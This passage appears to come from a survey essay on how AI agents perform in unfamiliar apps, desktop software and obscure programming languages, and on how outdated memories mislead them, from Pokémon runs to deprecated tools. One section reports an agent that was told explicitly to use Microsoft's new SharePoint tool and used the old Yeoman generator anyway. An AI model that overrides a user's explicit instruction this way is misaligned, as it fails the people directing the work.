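Agents that scored higher in the original apps mostly lost more percentage points in the new ones. On AndroidWorld's templates, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% in the original apps to 52.1% in the new ones, and GPT-5.1 fell from 60.4% to 41.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell from 20.7% to 17.7%. Some of this difference comes from the scale, since an agent that starts at 21% can't lose 29 points.

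Log-odds allow a fairer comparison. On the same templates, Gemini fell by about 1.4 in log-odds and Qwen3-VL-8B by about 0.2, so Gemini did lose more. The pattern is weaker on the new templates, where Gemini fell from 79.0% to 58.9% and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a much weaker agent, fell from 35.2% to 16.5%. Both falls are about 1.0 in log-odds.

Gemini also still scored far above the small models in the new apps. Its large loss means its score in the original apps overstates how well it handles other apps, not that it handles them worse than agents with smaller losses do. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and AnyAppBench hasn't yet shown whether newer models have the same gap.

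### Public knowledge or practice on the benchmark?

The original apps in AnyAppBench are not consistently better known than the new ones, so the benchmark doesn't compare famous software with obscure software. Most of the originals are open-source apps such as Markor and Pro Expense, which few people would recognise. Rawles and colleagues looked for apps with more than a million downloads, but included some less popular ones if their interfaces followed common patterns. Some of the new apps are well known, including Total Commander, a file manager that began on Windows in the 1990s. Agents averaged 32% in Total Commander and 48% in Material Files.

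The original apps all come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that developers have used heavily for both training and testing. (Material Files may be an exception, since AndroidWorld lists only an app called "Files".) The gap may therefore come from the models' practice in these apps rather than from what they read about them.

One agent provides fairly direct evidence of this. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes training a small model on more than 7,000 tasks generated from AndroidWorld. AnyAppBench tested what appears to be the same agent, along with Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the family that UI-Voyager builds on. On AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps, UI-Voyager scored 33 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B. Its lead shrank to 11 points on the same templates in new apps, and to 2 points on new templates in the original apps. It seems to have learned AndroidWorld's tasks much more than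 it learned the apps. On a leaderboard that included only AndroidWorld, its score of 53.9% would have placed it well ahead of many agents that were about as good at everything else.

Practice on specific tasks can't explain the average gap, though. Across the 13 agents, the drop averaged 13.3 points on AndroidWorld's templates and 13.8 on the new ones. If the agents had rehearsed the benchmark's tasks, the drop should have been smaller on the new templates. Practice in the apps could still explain the gap, because the new templates use the same original apps. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites an experiment with a version of AndroidWorld that sets some apps aside, in which practice in the target app improved an agent's performance in that app.

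The two Google apps, Contacts and Clock, are the best hint that wide use matters. They have the largest drops, at 39 and 30 points, whereas the other eight categories average about 9. Both apps are on a huge number of phones, and far more people have written about them than about Retro Music. But two apps are very little evidence. Better design could also explain the drops, as could training, since both apps are likely to be on the emulated phones that developers use to train agents.

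The tasks may also be harder in the new apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* chose these apps for the variety of their interfaces and dropped near-duplicates, while Rawles and colleagues had favoured typical designs, so the new apps may be less conventional on average. The human check established that every task was possible, but not that it was equally easy in every app. If people who had never used any of the apps also did worse in the new ones, some of the gap would not be due to the agents' prior knowledge.

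The researchers accept that they can't call the new apps unseen, because they don't know what the proprietary models were trained on. A closed-book quiz on all 52 apps would help explain why agents score differently on them. If scores within a category rose with quiz results, that would point to knowledge of the app. A remaining gap between apps with equal quiz results would suggest practice with the app or the app's design.

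### Sub-goals and failure labels

An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know how to break the task down. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals from the instruction, without seeing the app. They gave the list to five of the agents and compared matched runs with and without it.

In five categories, including text messages and contacts, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9%. In the other five, including calendars and notes, it fell from 18.3% to 14.8%. The sub-goals did not close the gap between original and new apps in either group. In the first group the gap grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, although the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have changed.

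This makes sense if the missing knowledge is specific to the app. A sub-goal such as "make the event repeat weekly" restates the request but leaves out that this calendar hides the setting until the user saves the event. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a tutorial for the app would help. The sub-goal lists may also have been poor, since Gemini wrote them without knowing what the app could do.

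The researchers also tried to find out why agents failed. Gemini labelled 4,529 failed runs as planning errors, errors in locating a control (grounding), a mixture of the two, problems with the harness's tools, problems with the app or the check, or unknown. A second model, from the Qwen family, labelled the same runs. For most agents, Gemini's most common label was planning, while Qwen's were grounding and tools. The two models gave the same label only 25.9% of the time, hardly better than chance.

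Human annotators labelled 559 failures, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 45.1%. Agreement rose to 75.3% when the researchers merged the labels into two groups, one for planning and grounding errors and one for everything else. By Gemini's labels, planning and grounding errors accounted for 79.5% of failures in the original apps and 75.2% in the new ones. That difference is small given how unreliable the labels are. Only one person labelled each run, so nobody knows how often people would agree with each other. The labels therefore don't show which step in the calendar example is most affected when an agent moves to an unfamiliar app.

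### Less popular apps in China

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison by popularity. Its tasks cover 80 Chinese apps and were run on real phones with real accounts. The "Base" set has 310 tasks in 12 apps, chosen as the most popular in their categories. The "Long-Tail" set has 340 tasks in the other 68 apps.

All 12 agents scored lower on the Long-Tail set. The best, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fell from 61.0% to 41.8%, and GPT-4o fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. The minimum number of steps averaged 5.6 in the Base set and 5.4 in the Long-Tail set, so longer tasks don't explain the drop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B also did worse within each band of task length, falling from 65.3% to 46.2% on tasks that need fewer than eight steps and from 53.5% to 27.5% on tasks that need 8 to 19.

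However, some of these "long-tail" apps, including Tencent Video, QQ Music, the review site Douban and Starbucks, have enormous numbers of users in China. The test therefore compares the most popular app in each category with a mixture of very popular and more specialised ones. If lower familiarity causes the drop, more obscure apps might produce a larger one.

The tasks are not matched either. One Base task is to search for Pokémon on the video site Bilibili, and one Long-Tail task is to choose Arsenal as the user's main team in a football app. An agent could find the second harder even if it knew both apps equally well. The Long-Tail tasks cover fewer kinds of function (11, against 28 for the Base tasks), which might make them easier overall, but nobody has measured this. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to unusual app structures, which could be unfamiliar to the agent, awkwardly designed,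 or both.

The agents are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and UI-TARS-1.5 from 2025, and most of the others are small open models. The result is useful mainly because the drop is consistent and doesn't involve AndroidWorld's apps.

### Desktop software

We can learn little about familiarity from the desktop experiment that sounds most relevant, in which *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two "unseen" interfaces, Tableau and MiniWord. The researchers included Tableau, a famous charting program, because it is rare in the data used to train agents to operate software, but the text used to train language models probably includes a lot about it. They built MiniWord, a text editor with an unusual layout and icons, themselves, so no model can have been trained on text about it, but it does the same job as many well-known editors.

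The five existing agents succeeded on 0–5% of tasks in Tableau and 0–6% in MiniWord. They succeeded on only 0–6% of long tasks in GIMP and 0–8% in LibreOffice, a free office suite, although both are popular programs that also appear in OSWorld. Nearly every score is too close to zero to reveal any effect of familiarity, so the low scores in Tableau and MiniWord can't be attributed to their new interfaces. The tasks also differ between programs, and the agents date from 2025, with the strongest running on GPT-5.

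The more informative result came from letting an agent explore the program first. Liu and colleagues' system opens each of a program's menus and controls to see where it leads. It records the sequences that work, called "skills", and combines them into longer procedures. After exploring with the small model Qwen-3-VL-8B, the system scored 25% in Tableau, 37% in MiniWord, 33% on the long GIMP tasks and 29% on the long LibreOffice tasks. Without exploring first, the same model had scored 0% on all four sets.

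Exploration therefore helped about as much in GIMP as in an editor that no model had seen before. This small model evidently hadn't learned the working procedures it needed from public text about GIMP. The comparison overstates the value of those procedures, though, because the system also gave the agent extra tools for precise actions, such as tracing an outline, and a second model that planned whole tasks in advance.

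Whether a program was used in training probably matters more here than how much people write about it. Liu and colleagues put the number of digital environments behind today's agents at around 100. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open models for operating computers, reports more than four million recorded steps of training across dozens of applications, a tiny fraction of desktop software. For agents trained this way, the difference between programs they trained on and programs they didn't could be larger than the difference between famous programs and obscure ones.

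A search found no late-2026 experiments that gave agents the same tasks in famous and obscure desktop programs. Recent work has concentrated on helping agents use specialised software. *OS-Wizard* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that explores such programs by following their documentation, or by opening menus and panels when it has none. Existing benchmarks can't easily fill the gap. For example, a comparison between Chrome and Blender in OSWorld 2.0 would rest on a single Blender task. A direct test would need something like AnyAppBench for the desktop. It would set the same task, such as cropping a photograph or totalling an invoice, in a popular program and an obscure one, neither of which was in the agents' training environments.

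## The same problem in a rarely used programming language

It is easier to set the same task in a famous programming language, such as Python, and an obscure one than in two desktop programs, because any general-purpose language can express any algorithm, given enough memory. Scoring is also simpler than in AnyAppBench, because a program that sorts numbers, for example, should print the same output in every language.

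The problem stays the same while the model's familiarity with the language changes. The amount of work may also change, because a solution that takes one line in Python can take thousands of characters in another language.

### A short program in Python and Brainfuck

Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has eight commands, each a single character. A program works on a row of memory cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. Here is a program that repeats a line of input, first in Python and then in Brainfuck:

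```
print(input())

,[.,]
```

In the Brainfuck version, the first comma reads a character into the current cell. The square brackets form a loop that runs until that cell contains 0, which happens when the input runs out. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one.

Adding one cell to another also takes little code. The loop `[->+<]` subtracts 1 from the current cell, moves right, adds 1 there and moves back, repeating until the first cell reaches 0. Adding two numbers that a user has typed is much harder, although Python still needs only one line for it. The character "5" arrives as the code 53, so the program must convert each digit, combine the digits of longer numbers, handle minus signs and results above 255, and then turn the answer back into characters.

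### Eighty problems in five odd languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 problems in Brainfuck and four other "esoteric" languages, which people mostly invent as puzzles or jokes. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the computer can read it in any of four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play, in which the characters are variables and the line "Speak your mind" prints one of them.

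The problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. An easy problem might be to add two integers, and a medium one to compute a factorial. The hard tier includes counting prime numbers, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for its problem. The models received documentation for the language, including its full set of commands, but not the tests.

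To show how rare these languages are, Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub repositories by topic tag in May 2026. They found 684,596 tagged Python and 648,084 tagged JavaScript, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. (The paper's table leaves out the fifth model, o4-mini.) The highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after seeing its test results and revising its program up to five times. The models solved only easy-tier problems in these languages. Giving them eight attempts per problem instead of one barely helped.

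Adding three worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference either. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the figures in their table work out to about five extra successes in 2,000 attempts, or 0.25 points. The examples also seem to be solutions to three of the benchmark's easy problems, although Sharma and Chopra say in the main text that they reveal no solutions. If so, the models, which scored zero in Whitespace, failed there even on problems whose answers were in the prompt.

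Examples can help when a language is close to one the model knows. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a very terse relative of Python.

An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* contained a much stronger conclusion, which is hard to believe given a second experiment published a few months later. *EsoLang-Bench* argued there that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable it to learn anything new.

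### Agents that could run code and keep files

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six coding agents but dropped Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs its programs, was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session. It could write files, run programs without limit and reuse its earlier work. It could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and after each submission it received only the number of hidden tests passed.

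GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. The first study had also tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The table compares GPT-5.4's best result in that study, under any of five prompting methods, with its result as an agent.

| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
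| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 48% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 48% |

Both studies gave the same model the same problems and a description of each language. The first study measured how much unfamiliarity hurt GPT-5.4 when it had to write out each program itself, with at most five revisions. It therefore did not find a fixed limit on what the model could do in unfamiliar languages.

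The test condition made a large difference in Whitespace. In the first study, every model scored zero, usually because it mixed visible characters into a program that may contain only invisible ones. Sharma and Chopra checked that neither the way models process text nor a badly worded prompt caused this, and suggested that the models had seen too few Whitespace programs. But three of the six agents in the second study solved every Whitespace problem. An agent can write a short Python script that outputs the right spaces and tabs instead of typing them itself.

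The first study's evidence that its documentation was sufficient has a similar weakness. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems using the documentation, but also had an interpreter to test them with. These conditions were closer to the agents' than to those of a model with a single attempt.

### Similar scores on SWE-Bench Verified

The same six agents score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified. For example, Opus 4.6 scores 79.6%, GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%. But their averages in the rarely used languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%.

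The order of two agents reverses, as with the invented agents A and B. Kimi K2.5 is 3.8 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Verified but 21 points behind it in the rarely used languages. An organisation choosing between them for work in an unusual in-house language would have learned little from SWE-Bench Verified.

The difference can't be attributed entirely to familiarity, though, because fixing a bug in Django requires different skills from writing a short program in Befunge. The 80 problems in Python are a better comparison, but they are so easy that nearly every model solves nearly all of them, which could hide large differences in general skill. The agents' scores also vary more on other popular benchmarks than on SWE-Bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, the six agents' scores span 33 points.

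The low score for Kimi K2.5 may also belong to a different model. The paper's appendix gives the model's identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier Kimi model. If Sharma and colleagues did run that model, they compared its score in the odd languages with a newer model's score on SWE-Bench Verified.

Differences in harness explain little of the result, at least for the best agents. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, and Kimi in OpenCode. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode, each solved only one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

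### Writing programs that write programs

The best agents did well in Brainfuck mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, a technique known as metaprogramming. Nothing in their instructions suggested this.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, including a five-character program to echo a line. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten 1,884-character attempt failed. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests.

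The library did the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck so error-prone. To move a value from cell 2 to cell 9 by hand, a programmer has to remember where the pointer is and type `[->>>>>>>+<<<<<<<]` without miscounting. A Python function can track the pointer, subtract 2 from 9 and print the right number of arrows. Opus 4.6 also wrote functions that it could reuse on later problems, for copying values, branching on a condition, and storing numbers as separate decimal digits with a sign. If a generated program failed, the model corrected the Python code and generated the program again.

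Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding it. Under the ban, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which the agents could also have used for other things, such as automated testing. Losing those other uses may explain some of the drop.

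Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with five in the first study. This suggests that testing and correcting its work helped a good deal, and that writing generators helped even more.

The agents needed to write their generators in a language they knew well enough to build tools in, but it did not have to be Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems using JavaScript and 79 using Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55, respectively.

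GPT-5.4's 98.8% in Brainfuck relies heavily on its familiarity with Python. The score is still a legitimate measure of whether an agent can get a job done in an unfamiliar language, since a real user would be glad of the Python script. The 29 out of 80 is closer to a measure of how well it can work directly in Brainfuck.

### Advice and working code

The researchers then tried to pass the successful strategy on to three weaker agents. In one condition, the agents received written advice based mainly on how Opus 4.6 had worked. The advice was to generate the code with Python, build reusable functions, store numbers as decimal digits and test thoroughly. In the other, they received similar advice and a small library of helper code, with no solutions to the benchmark's problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

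| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice alone raised the number of problems solved by at most four. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 mini improved greatly in both languages. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents could follow the idea but could not write the code needed to carry it out. For example, the advice included writing a function that subtracts one long number from another, but the agents still had to get every pointer movement right. The library gave them finished functions. That wasn't enough for Haiku 4.5, which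 still had to combine the functions into complete programs.

That explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Befunge library consisted mainly of a simulator for checking programs, and the agents could already run Befunge programs as often as they liked. It isn't clear why a second way to run them would raise the number of problems GPT-5.4 mini solved from 11 to 64.

Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of a workable approach. Raising the limit on how many times an agent could run code on each problem helped Opus 4.6 solve more of them, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with no limit. Opus 4.6 also solved all of the first 20 Befunge problems with about half as much output as Sonnet 4.6, so it didn't succeed simply by producing more output.

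### Rare, or hard by design?

The languages in these experiments are difficult as well as rare. Brainfuck's creator designed it to have the smallest possible compiler, and Whitespace code consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A person who had never programmed would probably find Python easier to learn than either of them. Models might therefore score low in Brainfuck because of its design, even if the web were full of Brainfuck tutorials.

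In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce AI systems to single-digit scores, since such systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new results in mathematics. They add that models still do well in somewhat less common languages such as Rust. They also cite an experiment in which models' accuracy on layered mathematical functions fell gradually as layers were added, whereas in the odd languages accuracy fell straight to zero above the easy tier.

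The first argument does not address the objection, which is that Brainfuck makes the answer hard to express. An olympiad medal is irrelevant to that difficulty. GPT-5.4 can already work out how to compute a factorial, since it does so in Python. The layered functions are a different kind of task, so a different pattern of decline is not surprising.

Rust is more relevant, but it shows only that moderate rarity barely lowers performance in a language designed for practical use. Rust also has far more users and documentation than any language on the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra say the benchmark's languages are difficult more because of their exotic design than because they are rare.

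Sharma and Chopra find further support in the models' mistakes. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but gave wrong answers. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs were invalid and did not run. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to the second group of languages being rarer. However, they counted 86 repositories for Befunge and 125 for Whitespace. The Whitespace count may be too high, because the tag is an ordinary word that people could also use for text-formatting projects. A different count, in the follow-up, found roughly one file in each of these two languages for every million Python files. Since Befunge and Whitespace are about equally rare, their different errors are easier to explain by the languages' design than by their rarity.

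Rarity also works poorly as the main explanation for the agents' scores. Brainfuck has by far the most repositories of the four languages in the follow-up, but the six agents did worst in it, averaging 35%. They averaged 84% in Whitespace and 48% in Shakespeare, which has only 11 repositories. Once agents could run code, the difficulty of writing a correct program seems to have mattered more than how much code in that language the models had seen.

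Familiarity may still have an effect. All four languages are extremely rare compared with Python, so comparing them with each other reveals little about the much larger difference between any of them and Python. We can't determine from these experiments how much of that larger difference is due to rarity. Sharma and Chopra accept this, and suggest inventing a small language with syntax as complex as that of a comparison language, then varying how much of it a model sees in training.

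Evaluators who cannot train models can test them in recent, little-used languages instead, which is cheaper. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses Gleam and MoonBit, which resemble mainstream languages but are unlikely to make up much of models' training data. If a model solved a problem in Python but failed it in Gleam, that would be better evidence of unfamiliarity than a failure in Brainfuck, because Gleam, unlike Brainfuck, was not designed to be difficult. However, the resemblance lets the model apply what it knows of similar languages. A model can also draw on such knowledge when it is tested on unfamiliar libraries in a known language, another common way to make ordinary code less familiar.

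### Larger programs in ordinary and obscure languages

A software engineer's informal experiment in 2026 comes closer to everyday programming. The engineer had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex without internet access, write two substantial programs in many languages, from very common ones to obscure ones such as J, a compact language for working with arrays.

The first program had to decompress files in the Zstandard format. The agents received the format's official specification but no tests. The second was a version of Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. For that program, the agents could see some tests, and the engineer scored their work on others.

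Programs in more widely used languages tended to be correct more often and to cost less to produce, but the link was only weak to moderate, and the experiment's write-up gives no exact figure for it. Results in the obscure languages were generally poor, though far better than in the first study of Brainfuck. These results are a more plausible guide to how popularity affects real work, because people write real software in most of these languages.

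A small gap in an agent's knowledge of a language can lower its score, as happened with Clojure. At the medium effort setting, 36 of 40 Clojure programs failed at least one decompression test because they used a conversion that gives an error for byte values from 128 to 255. An experienced Clojure programmer would probably know to use a different one. At the highest effort setting, only 5 of 40 failed, so the agents could often make up for the gap by working longer. Agents also did much better in Clojure on the Pandoc task, so a ranking of languages based on decompression alone would have been badly misleading.

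The difficulty of the language matters here too. Agents did badly on both tasks in assembly language, which gives instructions directly to the processor. They did especially badly on Pandoc, but people would also find it very hard to write Pandoc in assembly. In an early version of the test, the agents wrote their decompression programs in C and compiled them to assembly, and they scored roughly as well as in other languages. The engineer treated this as a fault in the set-up and stopped it, but the best agents used much the same trick in Brainfuck.

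The engineer warns against drawing firm conclusions, especially about any single language, because two tasks are too few and many failures had specific causes, like Clojure's conversion error. A third task, implementing the rules of a complicated board game, was no help in comparing the languages because scores were near zero in all of them.

The set-up was also unreliable. AI agents had built most of it. The engineer had them fix more than 100 faults, counting a fault once for each language it affected, and expected that others remained. Some languages had very old compilers, some lacked standard tools, and some came with extra help. Such faults could easily be more common in obscure languages, whose tools are often less well maintained, and their effects would then look like effects of unfamiliarity.

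## When remembered knowledge lowers the score

In most of the comparisons between apps and between languages, agents did worse where they probably knew less. But knowledge can also lower a score if it is wrong for the program used in the test. A model may recall a fact that is true of a sequel, an older release or a similar product, and act on it without checking the program, as an agent without that memory would have to. It may then explain away anything the program shows that contradicts the fact.

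These mistakes have at least three sources. A model may confuse two versions of the same program. It may use an old tool that many tutorials cover when the task calls for the tool's replacement. Or it may have learned only part of how a program works and fill the gaps with plausible but invented details.

### A search for tea

The best-documented case of version confusion comes from Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt to finish it. The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes this run and a second one.

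In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and hands it over. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the player has to bring the guard a special item called Tea instead. Gemini several times acted as if it needed the Tea, which does not exist in Blue, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The same memory would have helped in FireRed. In Blue it was probably worse than no memory, because a player who knows nothing about the game can see that the guard is thirsty and try an ordinary drink. Nothing on the screen directly contradicted Gemini's belief, since failing to find the item in one building could just mean that it was in another.

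The harness may have prolonged the search. It kept a list of goals and replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns, so a false belief could pass from one summary to the next. Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it can take a very long time to undo. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to catch hallucinations, but it also contributed to some of these fixations.

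Agents can persist just as firmly in mistakes that have nothing to do with training. *Research Notes*, an anonymous developer's 2025 account, describes Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 playing Pokémon Red, the companion version of Blue. The models often dismissed the label giving their location as wrong, although it came straight from the game's memory. o3 misjudged the position of some objects by a couple of squares and stuck to the mistake for hundreds of actions.

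Sometimes the agent ignored a remembered fact that was correct and would have helped. All three models knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the scene. When an agent pursues something that isn't there, an evaluator therefore has to find out where the belief came from. Gemini's belief about the Tea almost certainly came from training, since the item is not in Blue.

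### Telling the model to disregard what it knows

Before the second run, which began in May 2025, Zhang changed the instructions to tell Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where each Pokémon appears. The aim was to prevent hallucinations and test the model's reasoning more cleanly. Google reports that this seems to have worked at least in part, because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. But the instruction may also have stopped Gemini from using correct knowledge and hurt its play in a few critical places.

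The instruction is therefore an imperfect control, because it discourages the use of both true and false memories. Comparing runs with and without it would show only the net effect. If the score stayed the same, the model's knowledge might have been irrelevant, or its benefits and harms might have cancelled out.

The model may also fail to follow the instruction. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The model received only screenshots and its own notes, and was instructed in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Oak. It didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. It also used the English names of towns and characters throughout,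 although the screen showed Chinese ones.

Hu concludes that a prompt can't remove such knowledge. One run with one wording can't establish that for every model, but it shows that an agent told to play as a novice may still know the game. Fable 5 did wait for the screen to confirm what it remembered, which may be the most an evaluator can expect from this kind of instruction. Changing the game's map or rules would be a stricter test.

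Gemini finished the second run in 406.5 hours, half the 813 hours of the first. It would be a mistake to credit the new instruction with the whole improvement, because several other things changed:

- Zhang used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's comparison of different Gemini models in the same harness shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal.
- The first run was for development, and Zhang altered the harness as Gemini ran into difficulties. The second had the finished harness from the start, including a tool for boulder puzzles that Zhang had added only after Gemini struggled with them near the end of the first run.
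- The routes differed. In the second run Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, a hard and optional dungeon that it had skipped before, which should have made the run longer.

Each set of conditions also had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck. To isolate the effect of the instruction, an evaluator would need several runs with it and several without it, using the same model and harness.

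### Pokémon in late 2026

Models have since become much better at these games. Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after more than a year of attempts by successive models. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to avoid tunnel vision, helped by tools such as saved screenshots.

As late as March 2026, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reported that models without a harness made essentially no progress in Pokémon Emerald. Fable 5 has since finished FireRed from screenshots alone, according to the Anthropic announcement that Hu set out to replicate. Hu's own run won the first of the game's eight gym badges at turn 1,785 and stopped after 2,000 turns. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in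 under a week by choosing from lists of options, with Claude Opus 5 helping when it got stuck.

Karten and colleagues point out that earlier runs used different games and harnesses, so nobody could tell how much the model contributed to the results. Fable 5's result largely rules out the harness as an explanation, but FireRed is among the best-documented games, so the effect of familiarity with the game remains unknown.

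Hu also tried Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, a sequel set mainly in another region. The model failed to cross the first route in 763 turns, even though Hu restarted the game along the way. In FireRed, it had crossed the first route in both directions by turn 278. Hu attributes the difference to the model remembering Crystal in less detail. That may be right, but Crystal's first route could also be harder to cross, and this is a single comparison.

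When Hu ran a Qwen model smaller than Fable 5 on Crystal, it confused the game with Red and Blue. It misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where those games begin, but Crystal begins in a different town with a different professor. Fable 5's Crystal run doesn't show that knowledge did any harm, because what the model recalled, such as the name of the next town, was correct.

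### Old tools that displace new ones

Old and new versions of software are often available at the same time, and most of the public text may be about the old one. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes an example from SharePoint, a system for company intranets and shared documents. Developers who write SharePoint add-ons have long used a generator based on a tool called Yeoman to create a new project's files. Microsoft was preparing to replace the generator with a new command-line tool and wanted to know whether AI agents would use it.

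When the testers asked an agent to set up a project, it ignored the new tool and wrote the Yeoman command from memory. When they then told it explicitly to use the new tool, the agent concluded that they were being imprecise and used Yeoman anyway. In one evaluation, the model reasoned that a standalone tool might have come out, but decided that the established one was still the standard approach.

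The agent never tried the new tool, so the result doesn't show how well it could have used it. Whether this would lower a benchmark score depends on what the benchmark checks. If the old generator still produced a working project, the agent would pass a check of the project but fail a check that it had used the new tool.

The name was part of the trouble, because "SharePoint Framework CLI" (command-line interface) could describe the old generator as well as the new tool. A human contractor who had used Yeoman for years might misunderstand it too. Microsoft argues that tools with distinctive names, such as Vite and Bun, avoid this problem. It advises developers to give the agent the exact command, `spfx create`, and to state that the old one is deprecated (no longer recommended and may be removed).

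Microsoft's explanation is that models have seen ten years of text about the old tool and only about six months' worth about the new one. That is plausible, but the testers didn't check it by varying the amount of text. The article is good evidence that displacement happens, but it doesn't show how often, since it doesn't name the model or give the number of trials.

### How often outdated knowledge causes errors

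In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to the APIs of popular Python libraries, such as NumPy and pandas, from versions released after December 2023. A library's API is the set of functions that other programs can call. Of the changes, 45 were deprecations or removals, 128 were modifications and 97 were additions. The researchers described each change to 11 models and asked for a short piece of code that used the updated function.

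On average, 74.6% of the answers at least partly adopted the change, and by the paper's definition, the code ran in 42.6% of those answers. The abstract presents 42.6% as a share of all the code, but by the paper's definition only about 32% of all answers both adopted the change and ran. When the researchers also supplied the function's full documentation, the share that ran rose from 42.6% to 66.4%.

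Outdated knowledge explains only some of these failures. Among the answers that did not adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the updated one. Old knowledge may also have caused some of the parameter errors, which accounted for 26.6% of the failures when the code ran, because a model that learned a function's old parameters could easily use them with the new version.

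The study can't show that knowing the old version was worse than knowing nothing. Ashik and colleagues deliberately chose libraries familiar to the models, so they had no unfamiliar library for comparison. Learning a new function from a one-sentence description may be hard in any library. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind current ones, and they wrote code from a prompt instead of working as agents that could run it and fix errors.

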